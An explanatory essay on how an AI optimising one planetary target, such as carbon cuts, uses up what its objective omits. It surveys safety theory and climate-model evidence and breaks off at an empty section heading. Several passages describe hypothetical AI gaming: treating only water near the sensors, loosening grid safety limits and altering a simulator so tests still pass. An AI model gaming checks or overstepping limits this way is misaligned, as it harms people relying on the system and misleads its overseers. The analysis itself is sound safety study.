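# How an AI given one planetary goal should account for side effects

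## Background: one number to improve, and everything it leaves out

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes while pursuing its objective but that is not part of that objective. How much harm it can do depends on the reach of the task. An AI that tidies an office may break a vase, while one that manages a planetary quantity, such as greenhouse gas emissions or the world's burden of disease, may use up farmland, water or air. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives a planetary example. People ask a machine to counter the rapid ocean acidification caused by rising carbon dioxide. The machine develops a new catalyst that makes ocean and atmosphere react extremely fast. The reaction restores the oceans' pH, the measure of their acidity, but it also consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and humanity slowly asphyxiates.

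The passage is four sentences long and includes no chemistry. Losing a quarter of the oxygen is probably too mild a change to cause the outcome it describes. People at sea level would get about as much oxygen per breath as people at 2,400 metres get today, and Bogotá is higher than that, though people who already live at 4,000 metres would be in serious trouble. The argument would still hold with a different figure, because the machine's users named only one quantity, and their request gave it no reason to prefer a method that spared the oxygen.

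An optimiser is any system that searches through possible plans for the one that scores best, using a score its designers wrote. A machine clever enough to invent the catalyst would probably know that people breathe, but that knowledge would change how it ranks plans only if breathing affected the score. Today's language models learn many unstated human preferences from their training text, so Russell's perfectly literal machine is an extreme case that doesn't describe them.

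Russell also imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. In another of his examples, a machine reduces energy use by persuading people to have fewer children. He sees omission as one of the most common patterns in such failures. The best plan for the stated objective often pushes something that people care about, but forgot to mention, to an extreme value. Engineers can find many of these omissions in a self-driving car's objective by using simulators and millions of miles of supervised driving, but Russell writes that "there are no simulators and no do-overs" for a superintelligent system with global impact.

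### Objective, proxy, side effect, gaming

An objective is the quantity that an optimiser has to increase or reduce, together with its scope and deadline. The optimiser pursues that quantity, which is nearly always a measurable proxy for what people want, such as ocean pH for thriving sea life or the number of infections for health.

In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned a language-model agent to each of five US states. The agents rescheduled travel between those states to slow the spread of COVID-19 in a simulation of the 2020 epidemic. In the main set-up, they could not reduce the total amount of travel. If 80,000 people went from one state to another over eight weeks, all 80,000 still had to go, but the agents could schedule 5,000 for the first week and 15,000 for the fourth. Total infections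 across the five states were 25.7% lower than in the recorded epidemic, and deaths were 34.0% lower.

The fixed total preserves travel, which an infection count leaves out, so the agents cannot win by closing the borders. It does not protect the timing of trips. A traveller who has to wait a month may miss a funeral or lose a job, but the study measures success by infections, deaths and the daily rates of each, so the delay does not count against the agents. That omission is tolerable in a simulation, but in a real epidemic the delay would be a side effect, and somebody would have to decide how much it mattered.

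*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard statement of the general problem. It describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others, so an optimiser may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. The designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody knows how to write out those constraints in full. Amodei and colleagues also expect side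 effects to be bad on average, because the present state of things already reflects some of what people like.

More computing power does not prevent negative side effects, because the fault is in the reward and a better search only exposes it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term to effects that would still occur if a perfect optimiser found the best possible plan for the reward as written. This excludes accidents that happen while a system is still learning.

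Gaming is a different failure, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, with or without intent. Amodei and colleagues call it reward hacking, and their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. In Russell's story the seas do recover, and the harm is the loss of oxygen. A machine that gamed the same objective might treat the water around the pH sensors and leave the rest of the ocean acidic. One plan can do both kinds of damage, but they need different remedies. Better measurement of the ocean would reveal that only the water near the sensors had been treated, but it would not prevent the loss of oxygen.

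### The same idea in a market

Economists encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. They call it an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't included in the price. Carbon dioxide emissions are the textbook example, and AI now provides a new one. Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, report an estimate by Harvard researchers that electricity for 403 of the largest US data centres put 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide into the air in a year. The operators pay for the electricity, but other people bear most of the cost of the warming.

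Side effects and negative externalities are not quite the same. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding the first as a proxy for avoiding the second, since a side effect that everybody likes is no reason to hold back. Climate policy adds a complication because its usual objective, reducing greenhouse gas emissions, is itself meant to correct an externality. When a government puts a price on carbon, people have more reason to cut emissions at the expense of things that still have no price, such as a village's groundwater or the birds in a forest.

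One proposed remedy, the impact penalty, is meant to work without a complete list of vases. The penalty is a weight times the distance the AI moves the world from a baseline, and designers subtract it from the AI's reward for the task. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison. Most proposals in the literature fit this form, according to Lindner and colleagues. Designers must choose the baseline, the way to measure distance, and the size of the weight.

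In the ocean example, a suitable measure of distance would count the lost oxygen even though nobody had mentioned oxygen, and a gentler method would score better. But it would also count the recovery of the oceans, which is the enormous change people asked for. Lindner and colleagues note that the approach assumes the environment already suits human preferences. This is reasonable for a robot in a living room but much less so for a task meant to correct the state of the planet.

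### Planners that already pursue a number

Governments, researchers and firms have been trying to improve specified numbers for decades, so we can study the results without waiting for a planetary AI. The existing tool most like an AI planner is the integrated assessment model, a computer model that combines economy, energy, land and climate. In its most common use, a research team enters assumptions about population, growth and the cost of technologies, and then a target, such as a ceiling on the carbon dioxide that the world may emit by 2100. The model searches for the cheapest way to meet the target, including which power stations to build and when, how much land to give to food, forest or fuel crops, and how much carbon dioxide to remove from the air. Costs late in the century usually count for less than costs today. Some models solve the whole century at once, and others go forward a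 few years at a time. A separate family, of which William Nordhaus's DICE is the best known, compares the damage from warming with the expense of preventing it, and so works out the target as well. In every design, "cheapest" covers only the costs that somebody put into the model, so if lost habitat has no cost there, losing it doesn't count against a plan.

In carbon markets, a regulator or standards body defines what counts as a tonne of avoided emissions, and firms earn money or meet a legal duty with each tonne they can show. Many clever people therefore search for the least expensive thing that fits the definition. Health programmes count cases prevented, children vaccinated or years of healthy life saved, and allocate money and staff accordingly.

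These cases are evidence about AI because the problem in Russell's story requires only a strong search and an incomplete score, neither of which is peculiar to machines. An integrated assessment model shows what literal optimisation does without any motive. Carbon markets are better evidence about gaming, since they show how long a written definition holds up once people can make money by stretching it. Health programmes add decades of measured effects on real people and ecosystems, which neither of the others can provide.

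The analogy has limits, and two of them probably lead the models to understate what a capable AI with control of real equipment could do. First, a model only produces a table of figures, which a ministry can ignore and usually changes, so an absurd plan does little harm beyond embarrassment. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems that only give recommendations to people have relatively limited potential for harm, while those that directly control industrial processes can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Second, a model is limited to the options its builders gave it. Its plan can include more fuel crops than anyone would like, but it cannot invent a catalyst.

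The comparison with firms is misleading in another way, because firms have aims of their own, chiefly profit. A firm that sells credits for tonnes it never saved may understand the purpose of the scheme and not care. An AI might produce the same result without such an aim, or not at all, so the frequency of cheating in carbon markets is poor evidence of how often an AI would cheat. The weak points that the cheating exposed carry over better to an AI. Firms also face courts, competitors and employees who talk to journalists, and a health programme has nurses who will quietly refuse a foolish instruction, but an AI planner would have those checks only if somebody built them.

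### What AI systems do now

In 2026, AI mostly supplies information to human planners. Muser Press' *Behind AI's carbon footprint, a potential climate tool* (2026) describes systems that forecast sun and wind for power companies and help trace emissions to individual facilities, which gives cities the inventories they need for climate plans. *ClimAgent* (2026) presents language-model agents that carry out open-ended climate analyses by themselves, but they still produce only analysis. In health, Shi and colleagues' agents have acted only inside a simulator, and the Center for Global Development's *Fixer or Shaper?* (2026) notes that little has been said about what AI could mean for how donors allocate health aid.

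The closest example of an AI being given a planetary target is the AI Village, an experiment in which a group of AI agents share a goal, a group chat, email and a virtual computer each. In October 2025 its organisers told the agents to "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" (AI Digest, 2025). A goal in 2026 was to reduce global suffering, and over five days the agents produced a website with fourteen pages of advice on dangers such as extreme heat, according to AI Digest, whose account is AI-written and carries a warning about inaccuracies. The agents lacked the means to achieve these goals. As far as public reports show, nobody has yet given an AI a planetary climate or health target together with the power to carry out its plan. Interest is growing, however. The voluntary pledge on data centres that negotiators launched at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026 also calls for using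 AI to tackle climate change, Borenstein and McDermott report.

Anyone who gave an AI such a target would first have to account for its side effects, and the work has a natural order. The designers write the objective, including its scope and deadline, and choose a baseline for measuring change. They list what the objective leaves out, find ways to measure effects that nobody listed, and decide how to weigh all of these against progress on the target. Then they limit how hard the AI may pursue the target and test it before it acts. Some plans need extra care at this stage because their effects last, or because people must keep them going once they start, as with solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Finally, someone must decide who may approve a plan and who can stop it.

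## Why an optimiser uses up what its objective omits

Russell's machine uses up oxygen because its score doesn't depend on oxygen. The same thing can happen in a more ordinary case that needs no new chemistry. Suppose a planner has to cut carbon dioxide by 10 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) a year at the lowest cost, and has three methods available. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Most it can deliver | Cost per tonne | Land |
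|---|---|---|---|
| Clean power | 6 Gt a year | $80 | none |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | 8 Gt a year | $50 | 50 million hectares per Gt |
| Direct air capture | 5 Gt a year | $200 | none |

Bioenergy with carbon capture means burning crops or wood for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Direct air capture uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air.

The planner starts with the cheapest method and works upward. It uses all 8 Gt of bioenergy, for $400 billion, and then 2 Gt of clean power, for $160 billion. The plan costs $560 billion a year and takes up 400 million hectares of land, over a fifth more than the area of India. The planner has data on the land each gigatonne needs and could report the total alongside the cost, but the total doesn't affect which plan it chooses.

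### Every unmentioned attribute falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain assumptions, an optimiser quite generally uses up what its objective omits. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each, other things being equal. True utility depends on all L attributes, but the designers cannot list them all, so they give the machine a proxy utility that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on a limited shared resource, and increasing any one uses more of it. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

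In the example planner, the attributes are tonnes cut, money saved and land left for other uses. L is three and J is two.

Theorem 1 is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose the machine has settled while the amount of land, an unmentioned attribute, is still above its floor. Giving up a little land would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could spend on something in the proxy to raise its score. A better state is therefore available, so the machine has not settled.

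The planner does the same with money. If its plan had 7 Gt of bioenergy and 3 Gt of clean power, it could move one gigatonne from clean power to bioenergy, which would save $30 billion and take another 50 million hectares. It would make the same swap even if it saved only $30. The swaps stop at 8 Gt only because there is no more bioenergy to buy, so the plan leaves as little land as the list of methods allows.

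Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, and no value can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

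### When the minimum is a disaster

Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this state may not even be worse than the alternatives, since an attribute's minimum value might be quite tolerable. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily low utility.

One condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that continuing to change the world in any direction eventually makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. The other condition is that at least one attribute the objective omits has a low enough minimum value. If both conditions hold, the final outcome does not depend on the choice of algorithm.

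Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the resource that the increase uses. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, compactness follows. As a planner keeps giving up land to save money, the remaining land becomes more valuable to people and further savings become less valuable.

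In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because a high minimum level of what the proxy omits can prevent the damage. In one of his examples, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy counts only happiness. The resource limit allows about 3.32 of each, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other. If the world starts with 3 of each, optimising the proxy lowers total value from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, the same optimisation raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because there is less beauty to lose.

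Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth argues that proxies can do harm in such a world too, and he replaces Compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor today, and that every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, a machine that fully optimises the proxy then leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

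This is probably the most useful test for a planetary objective, because the designers can apply it to one omitted thing at a time. Oxygen passes easily if its floor is an atmosphere without any, since no improvement in the oceans would make up for that. Land in the example planner is a harder case, because its floor is today's land less 400 million hectares. Whether that world would be worse than the present depends on what was growing there and how much good the 10 Gt does. It could easily be worse if the crops displaced farms that feed hundreds of millions of people, but it might not be if they replaced poor, little-used pasture.

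The floor also depends on what the machine can do. The example planner stops at 400 million hectares because its list of methods is fixed, while Russell's machine had a new catalyst, which lowered the floor for oxygen from roughly today's level to a lethal one. A more capable AI can push more attributes further down, so an omission that did little harm in a weak planner may become very harmful as the planner's abilities grow.

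### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose

Their first remedy is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the proxy weighs the mentioned attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. The example planner could take no land, so it would have to use all 6 Gt of clean power and 4 Gt of direct air capture, and the cost would rise from $560 billion to $1,280 billion. That may be more protection than anybody wants. The designers would also need to know to hold land constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make a machine do this for a large and unknown set of attributes.

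The second remedy is for people to review the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, one that gives up no more of the unmentioned attributes than its gains in the proxy require. They prove that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small gains in the proxy are real gains. People then have to replace the proxy before the world has changed too much.

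This works only if the machine is slower than the people supervising it and doesn't interfere when they change its objective. A bioenergy programme might meet the first requirement, since planting an area larger than India would take many years and people would notice, but the reaction in Russell's story would be well under way before the first review.

The two remedies work best together. If people pick out the most and least sensitive attributes at each step, and the machine trades only between those two while holding everything else constant, the process converges on the best possible state. This requires diminishing returns, as well as all the conditions that make each remedy difficult on its own.

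### How much a safe objective would have to contain

The attribute model assumes a neat list of things that people value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) drop this assumption and ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to be safe. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which designers fix in advance and which score only outcomes. "Cut 10 Gt a year by any means" is an example, but "Build solar farms at these sites" is not, because it concerns actions.

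They define catastrophe using two reference points. The upper one is the best that people can expect from a machine that knows nothing about the world or their wishes. An untrained robot, for example, will fall over and lie there while life goes on around it. The lower one is what people can expect when an extremely capable machine pursues an objective unrelated to their wishes and rearranges the world into an arbitrary state. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between the two.

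On this definition, the danger comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. An AI that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the safety limits that trigger them. It might then alter the simulator so that the software still passed the tests, leaving the grid open to a catastrophic blackout.

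Their main theorem is a lower bound. Let v be the catastrophe threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome. Let q be the expected value of optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the attainability, which is the chance that a capable machine aiming for one exact outcome could bring it about, taking the outcome with the best chance. A safe objective must then contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want, where

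D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

D gets larger as good outcomes get rarer, and in simple cases it is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p makes the bound much larger, because the outcome that the objective ranks first may be impossible, so the outcomes it ranks second, third and so on must also be safe. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, about a million of the top-ranked outcomes must be safe.

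For the grid software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures are illustrative, and other values give a very different answer. With v at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Developers train AI systems on far more data than that. The theorem shows safety to be impractical only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare or individually very hard to reach, though a low bound wouldn't prove that a short objective was safe. Nobody has measured how rare good outcomes are in the real world, or how hard each is to reach.

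The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. People's wishes don't fit this assumption, since anyone who objects to losing a quarter of the oxygen will also object to losing a third. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, though the groups remain independent of each other. They argue that this barely helps, but they base the argument on a special case in which reaching a group is no easier than reaching a single outcome. A planetary planner's situation seems very different. The short sentence "The atmosphere keeps its oxygen" covers an enormous range of futures, and almost any plan can comply with it.

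Another way around the bound is to compare the result with what would have happened anyway. In this model a machine that does nothing useful is safe, and "do nothing" is a very short instruction, but it doesn't count as an objective because it refers to an action, and the outcomes of doing nothing differ from one possible world to the next. An objective that makes this comparison is therefore outside the theorem, which is some encouragement for impact penalties.

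### Limiting capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues present their bound as a formal version of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information there is about people's wishes, some proxy containing only that information, combined with some limit on how hard the machine optimises, gives a better result than the harmless default. The limit is a penalty that grows as the machine's choice of plans moves away from a random pick among the best uninformed plans.

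Optimising a proxy a little helps, because a proxy that is even slightly right points in a good direction on average. Optimising it harder leads to outcomes where the proxy is wrong, and in some experiments stronger agents did worse for this reason.

For a planner, the proof's weak point is its proxy, which consists of people's true wishes, scaled down, plus random noise. An objective that leaves out land is systematically wrong, because the cheaper method is also the one that takes land, so even a gentle push towards lower cost does some damage. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right limit or how large the benefit would be. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the machine works.

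### Which assumptions a planetary planner meets

Theorem 1 assumes that giving up some of any attribute always makes it possible to increase the others. Critics can fairly object that this assumption builds in the problem. It holds for land, water and money, but pursuing the target can also improve some things the objective omits. For example, closing a coal plant cuts both carbon dioxide and soot, and making the air dirtier again would not help meet a carbon target.

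The example planner takes land only when doing so lowers its costs. If clean power cost $40 a tonne instead of $80, the planner would use all 6 Gt of it and only 4 Gt of bioenergy. Its land use would fall by half, to 200 million hectares, even though its objective still omitted land. An omission therefore does harm when the omitted thing is a useful input. A planetary task has so many inputs that its objective will almost certainly omit some useful ones.

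Both theories describe where optimisation ends, but not how fast it gets there. In the example, the planner gets there at once, but a real programme would take decades, during which people could change the objective. They might not, because a target written into a treaty or a law can be difficult to revise. The theories also assume an optimiser far more capable than current ones. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, so it is not explicitly optimising an outcome when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

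In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure harm by degrees. Their scale runs from the value of the world if nobody deploys the machine down to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A machine's performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it loses at least half of the difference. In their toy example the two values are 7.8 and 0, so the threshold for degree 0.5 is 3.9. A broken vase would have a degree near 0. The example planner's use of land would be terrible for many people, but it would leave most of what humanity has built, so its degree would probably be low too. Losing the oxygen would have a degree close to 1.

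The paper also observes that people evolved on Earth and so need the oxygen it has. This casts doubt on another assumption of the earlier bound, that what people want is unrelated to what the world makes attainable. It also means designers can learn something about what to protect by looking at the world as it is.

Even if the designers list everything, the objective may still fail, because it can count every attribute and trade them at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant's AI that gets credit for both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong rates, its best plan gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves only that such objectives exist, and doesn't estimate how often designers or training would produce one. But the example planner could easily have this fault.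 If the planner counted land but gave it too little weight, it would still take all 400 million hectares.

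## Writing the objective: what counts, and by what date

The example planner took 400 million hectares because its objective left out land. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran nearly the same experiment in a model of the world economy. In *The Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Agriculture, Land Use* (2009), Wise, Calvin and colleagues reached the same target, 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air in 2095, with each of two taxes. One tax applied only to carbon from fossil fuels and industry. The other also applied to carbon that escapes from soils and plants when people clear land, and it rewarded landowners whose land gained carbon.

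Both taxes reached 450 ppm, so anyone who checked only the objective would have seen two equal successes.

| | Tax on fossil and industrial carbon | Tax on all carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in 2095 | 450 ppm | 450 ppm |
| Carbon released from land, 2005–2095 | 419 billion tonnes | 24 billion tonnes |
| Tax needed | high | about 70% lower |
| Wheat price late in the century, compared with 2005 | more than 10 times | about 3 times |

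### What the narrow tax did to land

The model, MiniCAM, divides the world into 14 regions and runs in 15-year steps. At each step it finds the prices at which supply equals demand for energy, crops and land. Landowners favour whatever use pays best, and no central planner directs them, so the carbon tax guides their choices as an objective would guide an AI's.

Under the narrow tax, a forest earned nothing for the carbon it held. Energy crops were valuable for their energy, and worth more to power stations with carbon capture, which were paid for the carbon dioxide they stored. Burning them with carbon capture became significant once the tax passed about $140 per tonne of carbon, or $38 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Energy crops eventually covered more land than all other crops combined, mostly replacing forest, grassland and pasture. At its peak, land clearing released more than 10 billion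 tonnes of carbon a year, compared with about 6 billion from the world's fossil fuels and industry in 1990.

Carbon from clearing land was untaxed, but it still raised the atmospheric concentration that the target limited. Power stations and factories had to cut their emissions further to compensate, which required a higher tax. The higher tax made energy crops more profitable, which led to more clearing. Taxing all carbon stopped this feedback. Wise and colleagues found that the tax could then be 60% lower for a target of 550 ppm and 70% lower for 450 ppm, and they expected the total cost to fall roughly in proportion.

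The target covered all the carbon in the air, but the tax that guided millions of landowners covered only part of it, and this omission made the target much harder to reach. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, a machine uses up what its objective omits because doing so raises its score. An AI that passes instructions to many other agents could recreate the tax's fault even if its own objective were complete.

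### Counting bioenergy as zero

MiniCAM does not tax the carbon released by burning crops for energy, because the plants recently took that carbon out of the air. This is reasonable only if changes in the carbon stored on the land are counted separately. Wood and crops release about as much carbon dioxide per unit of energy as fossil fuels do. Burning them helps if the carbon they contain would otherwise be in the air, for instance if they grew on poor land that previously held little carbon, or if they are waste that would soon have rotted.

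National greenhouse gas accounts use the same convention. A country that fells a forest for fuel reports the lost carbon under land use, and whoever burns the wood reports zero, so nobody counts the carbon twice. The method works as long as both accounts matter equally. But the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, limited developed countries' emissions from energy and put no limit on developing countries' emissions from land. Europe could therefore burn biodiesel from palm plantations that had replaced forest in Southeast Asia and treat it as carbon-free, while no limit applied to the carbon from the forest. The European Union's emissions trading law of 2003 also set the emission factor for biomass at zero and did not cover land use.

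The narrow tax in MiniCAM applies this rule to the whole world, at a price that rises for most of a century. Real countries have national parks, planning laws and voters, so the result would probably be less extreme. Wise and colleagues suggest that reality may lie somewhere between no control over land and a uniform price on land carbon.

### What the wider tax still left out

In the model, when the tax covered all carbon, forests expanded and cropland and pasture shrank. Farmers grew only 2% more wheat in 2095 than in 2005, but their revenue from it roughly tripled, which implies the price nearly tripled too. Without climate policy, crop prices fell over the century.

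Food prices rose because farmers now had to compete for land with forest that earned money if left standing. Energy crops were only part of the cause. Wise and colleagues also modeled a 500 ppm target without energy crops, and the price of maize still rose. Until about 2065, maize cost more in that run than under the narrow tax with energy crops allowed. People in the model also moved away from beef and other foods whose production emits a lot of carbon, according to the team's article in *Science*, *Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Land Use and Energy*.

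The harm from a tripled wheat price depends on who is buying. Average income in the model grows more than sevenfold worldwide and more than fifteenfold in developing regions, so most people could afford the bread. But some people's incomes will grow much less than the average, and the tax did not depend on whether anyone went hungry. Later studies estimate that harm directly. Calvin, Wise and colleagues (2014) compared five policies for land and bioenergy and found a similar trade-off. Comprehensive land policies reduced emissions from clearing but affected the cost of food, while taxes and limits on bioenergy hardly changed food prices but could make carbon and energy more expensive.

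Wise and colleagues left out more than food. They list many services that wild land provides, including clean water, flood protection, pollination and pest control, but their wider tax pays only for carbon storage. They also left out nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertiliser produces, and assumed that today's water supplies would continue indefinitely. They call water perhaps the most important subject for future work.

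The one service that Wise and colleagues did add, carbon storage, has a very large value. At $100 a tonne, the roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon in the world's soils and plants would be worth $200 trillion. With a 5% return, storing it would be worth $10 trillion a year, which they compare to the output of the US economy. An objective can evidently omit something that large and still look sensible to the people who wrote it.

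### Partial fixes

A tax on all land carbon would be very hard to administer, because someone would have to measure the carbon in the world's soils and pay or charge every landowner. Calvin, Edmonds and Wise (2010), in *Bioenergy and the importance of land use policy in a carbon-constrained world*, tried simpler rules in a later version of the same model. They used the same tax on energy and industry in every run, starting at about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 and rising by 5% a year, and compared the resulting concentrations.

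| Rule for land | Carbon dioxide in 2095 |
|---|---|
| Pay for all carbon, above and below ground | 480 ppm |
| Pay for carbon above ground only | less than 485 ppm |
| Protect 95% of forests from clearing | 499 ppm |
| Pay for carbon in forests only | 514 ppm |
| Protect 50% of forests | about 525 ppm |
| Tax bioenergy, at any of four rates | 530 ppm or more |
| Protect 10% of forests | 562 ppm |
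| No rule | 570 ppm |

In the simulation, paying only for forest carbon partly backfired. The world's forests more than doubled in area between 2005 and 2095, but landowners made room for them by clearing grassland and shrubland, which hold a great deal of carbon in their roots. Emissions from land in 2020 were higher than they would have been with no climate policy. Protecting 95% of existing forest worked better and didn't require measuring carbon, although energy crops then spread over pasture and grassland instead.

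A low tax on bioenergy didn't stop most of the clearing, and a high one effectively banned bioenergy, which raised emissions from the energy system. The best rate was somewhere in between, but even that gave landowners no reason to plant trees.

Calvin and colleagues describe paying for above-ground carbon as nearly as effective as paying for all carbon, and this is true when the result is measured in parts per million. But paying only for above-ground carbon left 65% less shrubland and 25% less grassland in 2095 than the full payment did. An AI scored in parts per million would rate the two plans almost equally, and would pick the one that left less shrubland if it were slightly cheaper.

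A measure can also improve because there is almost nothing left to protect. In one model run, Wise and colleagues assumed no climate policy and no improvement in crop yields after 2005. Emissions from land clearing peaked at 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2035, then fell almost to zero by the end of the century because farmers had converted virtually all the world's wild land. An AI told to end emissions from land clearing by 2100 could meet that goal either by protecting the forests or by clearing them all before then.

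### A target due in 2100

The 450 ppm target also had a date, and it applied only on that date. Under the narrow tax, the concentration rose to 504 ppm and stayed above 450 ppm throughout the second half of the century. Climate researchers call this overshoot, which means exceeding a target and returning to it later. To bring the temperature back down, the world generally has to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits, which is called net-negative emissions.

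The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, included 90 pathways consistent with 1.5°C of warming in its special report on that goal. *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2020) reports that in all but one of them, the world eventually removes more carbon dioxide than it emits. In the median pathway, it removes a net 12 Gt a year by 2100.

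Johansson and colleagues suspected that much of this came from the way modellers write the target. They tested the idea with GET-Climate, which finds the cheapest mix of energy technologies for the whole century at once, and with a revised version of DICE. They started with a limit on radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap per square metre of the Earth's surface, and applied it only from 2100 onwards. Then they took the temperature that each model had reached in 2100 and ran the model again with that temperature as a ceiling for the entire period. GET-Climate gave these totals for 2020 to 2100, in gigatonnes of carbon dioxide:

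| Target | Net-negative emissions | All removal | All emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing of 2.2 watts per square metre in 2100 | 400 | 1,010 | 1,430 |
| Ceiling of 1.6°C | 170 | 980 | 1,430 |
| Forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre in 2100 | 240 | 810 | 1,600 |
| Ceiling of 1.8°C | 80 | 800 | 1,660 |
| Forcing of 3.4 watts per square metre in 2100 | 50 | 530 | 2,200 |
| Ceiling of 2.3°C | 10 | 490 | 2,190 |

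The column for net-negative emissions counts removal only where it exceeds the emissions of the same year. For the strictest pair of targets, the ceiling cut net-negative emissions by more than half. The reduction was even larger in the revised DICE, where very small amounts remained under each ceiling.

### Why the deadline invites delay

Most of the difference comes from discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones. GET-Climate uses a rate of 5% a year, at which a cost of $100 in 2100 counts for only about $2 in 2020. Suppose a planner can prevent a tonne of emissions now for $50, or let it happen and remove a tonne in 2100 for $200. The later option appears to cost about $4, so the planner waits. A temperature ceiling prevents much of this delay, because the extra warming would exceed the limit long before 2100. A lower discount rate also helps. Johansson and colleagues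 cite a 2019 study by Emmerling and colleagues, which showed that a lower rate leads to larger near-term emissions cuts and less reliance on net-negative emissions in a model.

Using forcing as the proxy adds a smaller incentive to wait. A tonne of carbon dioxide has its greatest effect on forcing when it is emitted. The effect then declines as oceans and plants absorb some of the gas, and after 100 years roughly 40% is left. Under a forcing limit that starts in 2100, a planner can therefore make up for a tonne emitted today by removing only about 0.4 tonnes in 2100. In the example, that lowers the apparent cost of waiting from $4 to $1.60.

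The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide arrives fairly soon and then stays, even as the forcing declines, because the oceans take up a lot of heat at first and less later. Undoing that warming requires removing about a full tonne. A planner that removes 0.4 tonnes meets the forcing limit but leaves more than half of the warming in place.

The 1.6°C ceiling still produced 170 Gt of net-negative emissions for a different reason, a trade-off with methane and nitrous oxide. In GET-Climate, removing extra carbon dioxide was cheaper than preventing some of the emissions of these other gases, many of which come from farming. When Johansson and colleagues gave the model a lower, fixed path for the other gases, the net-negative emissions almost disappeared.

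### Removal hardly changes

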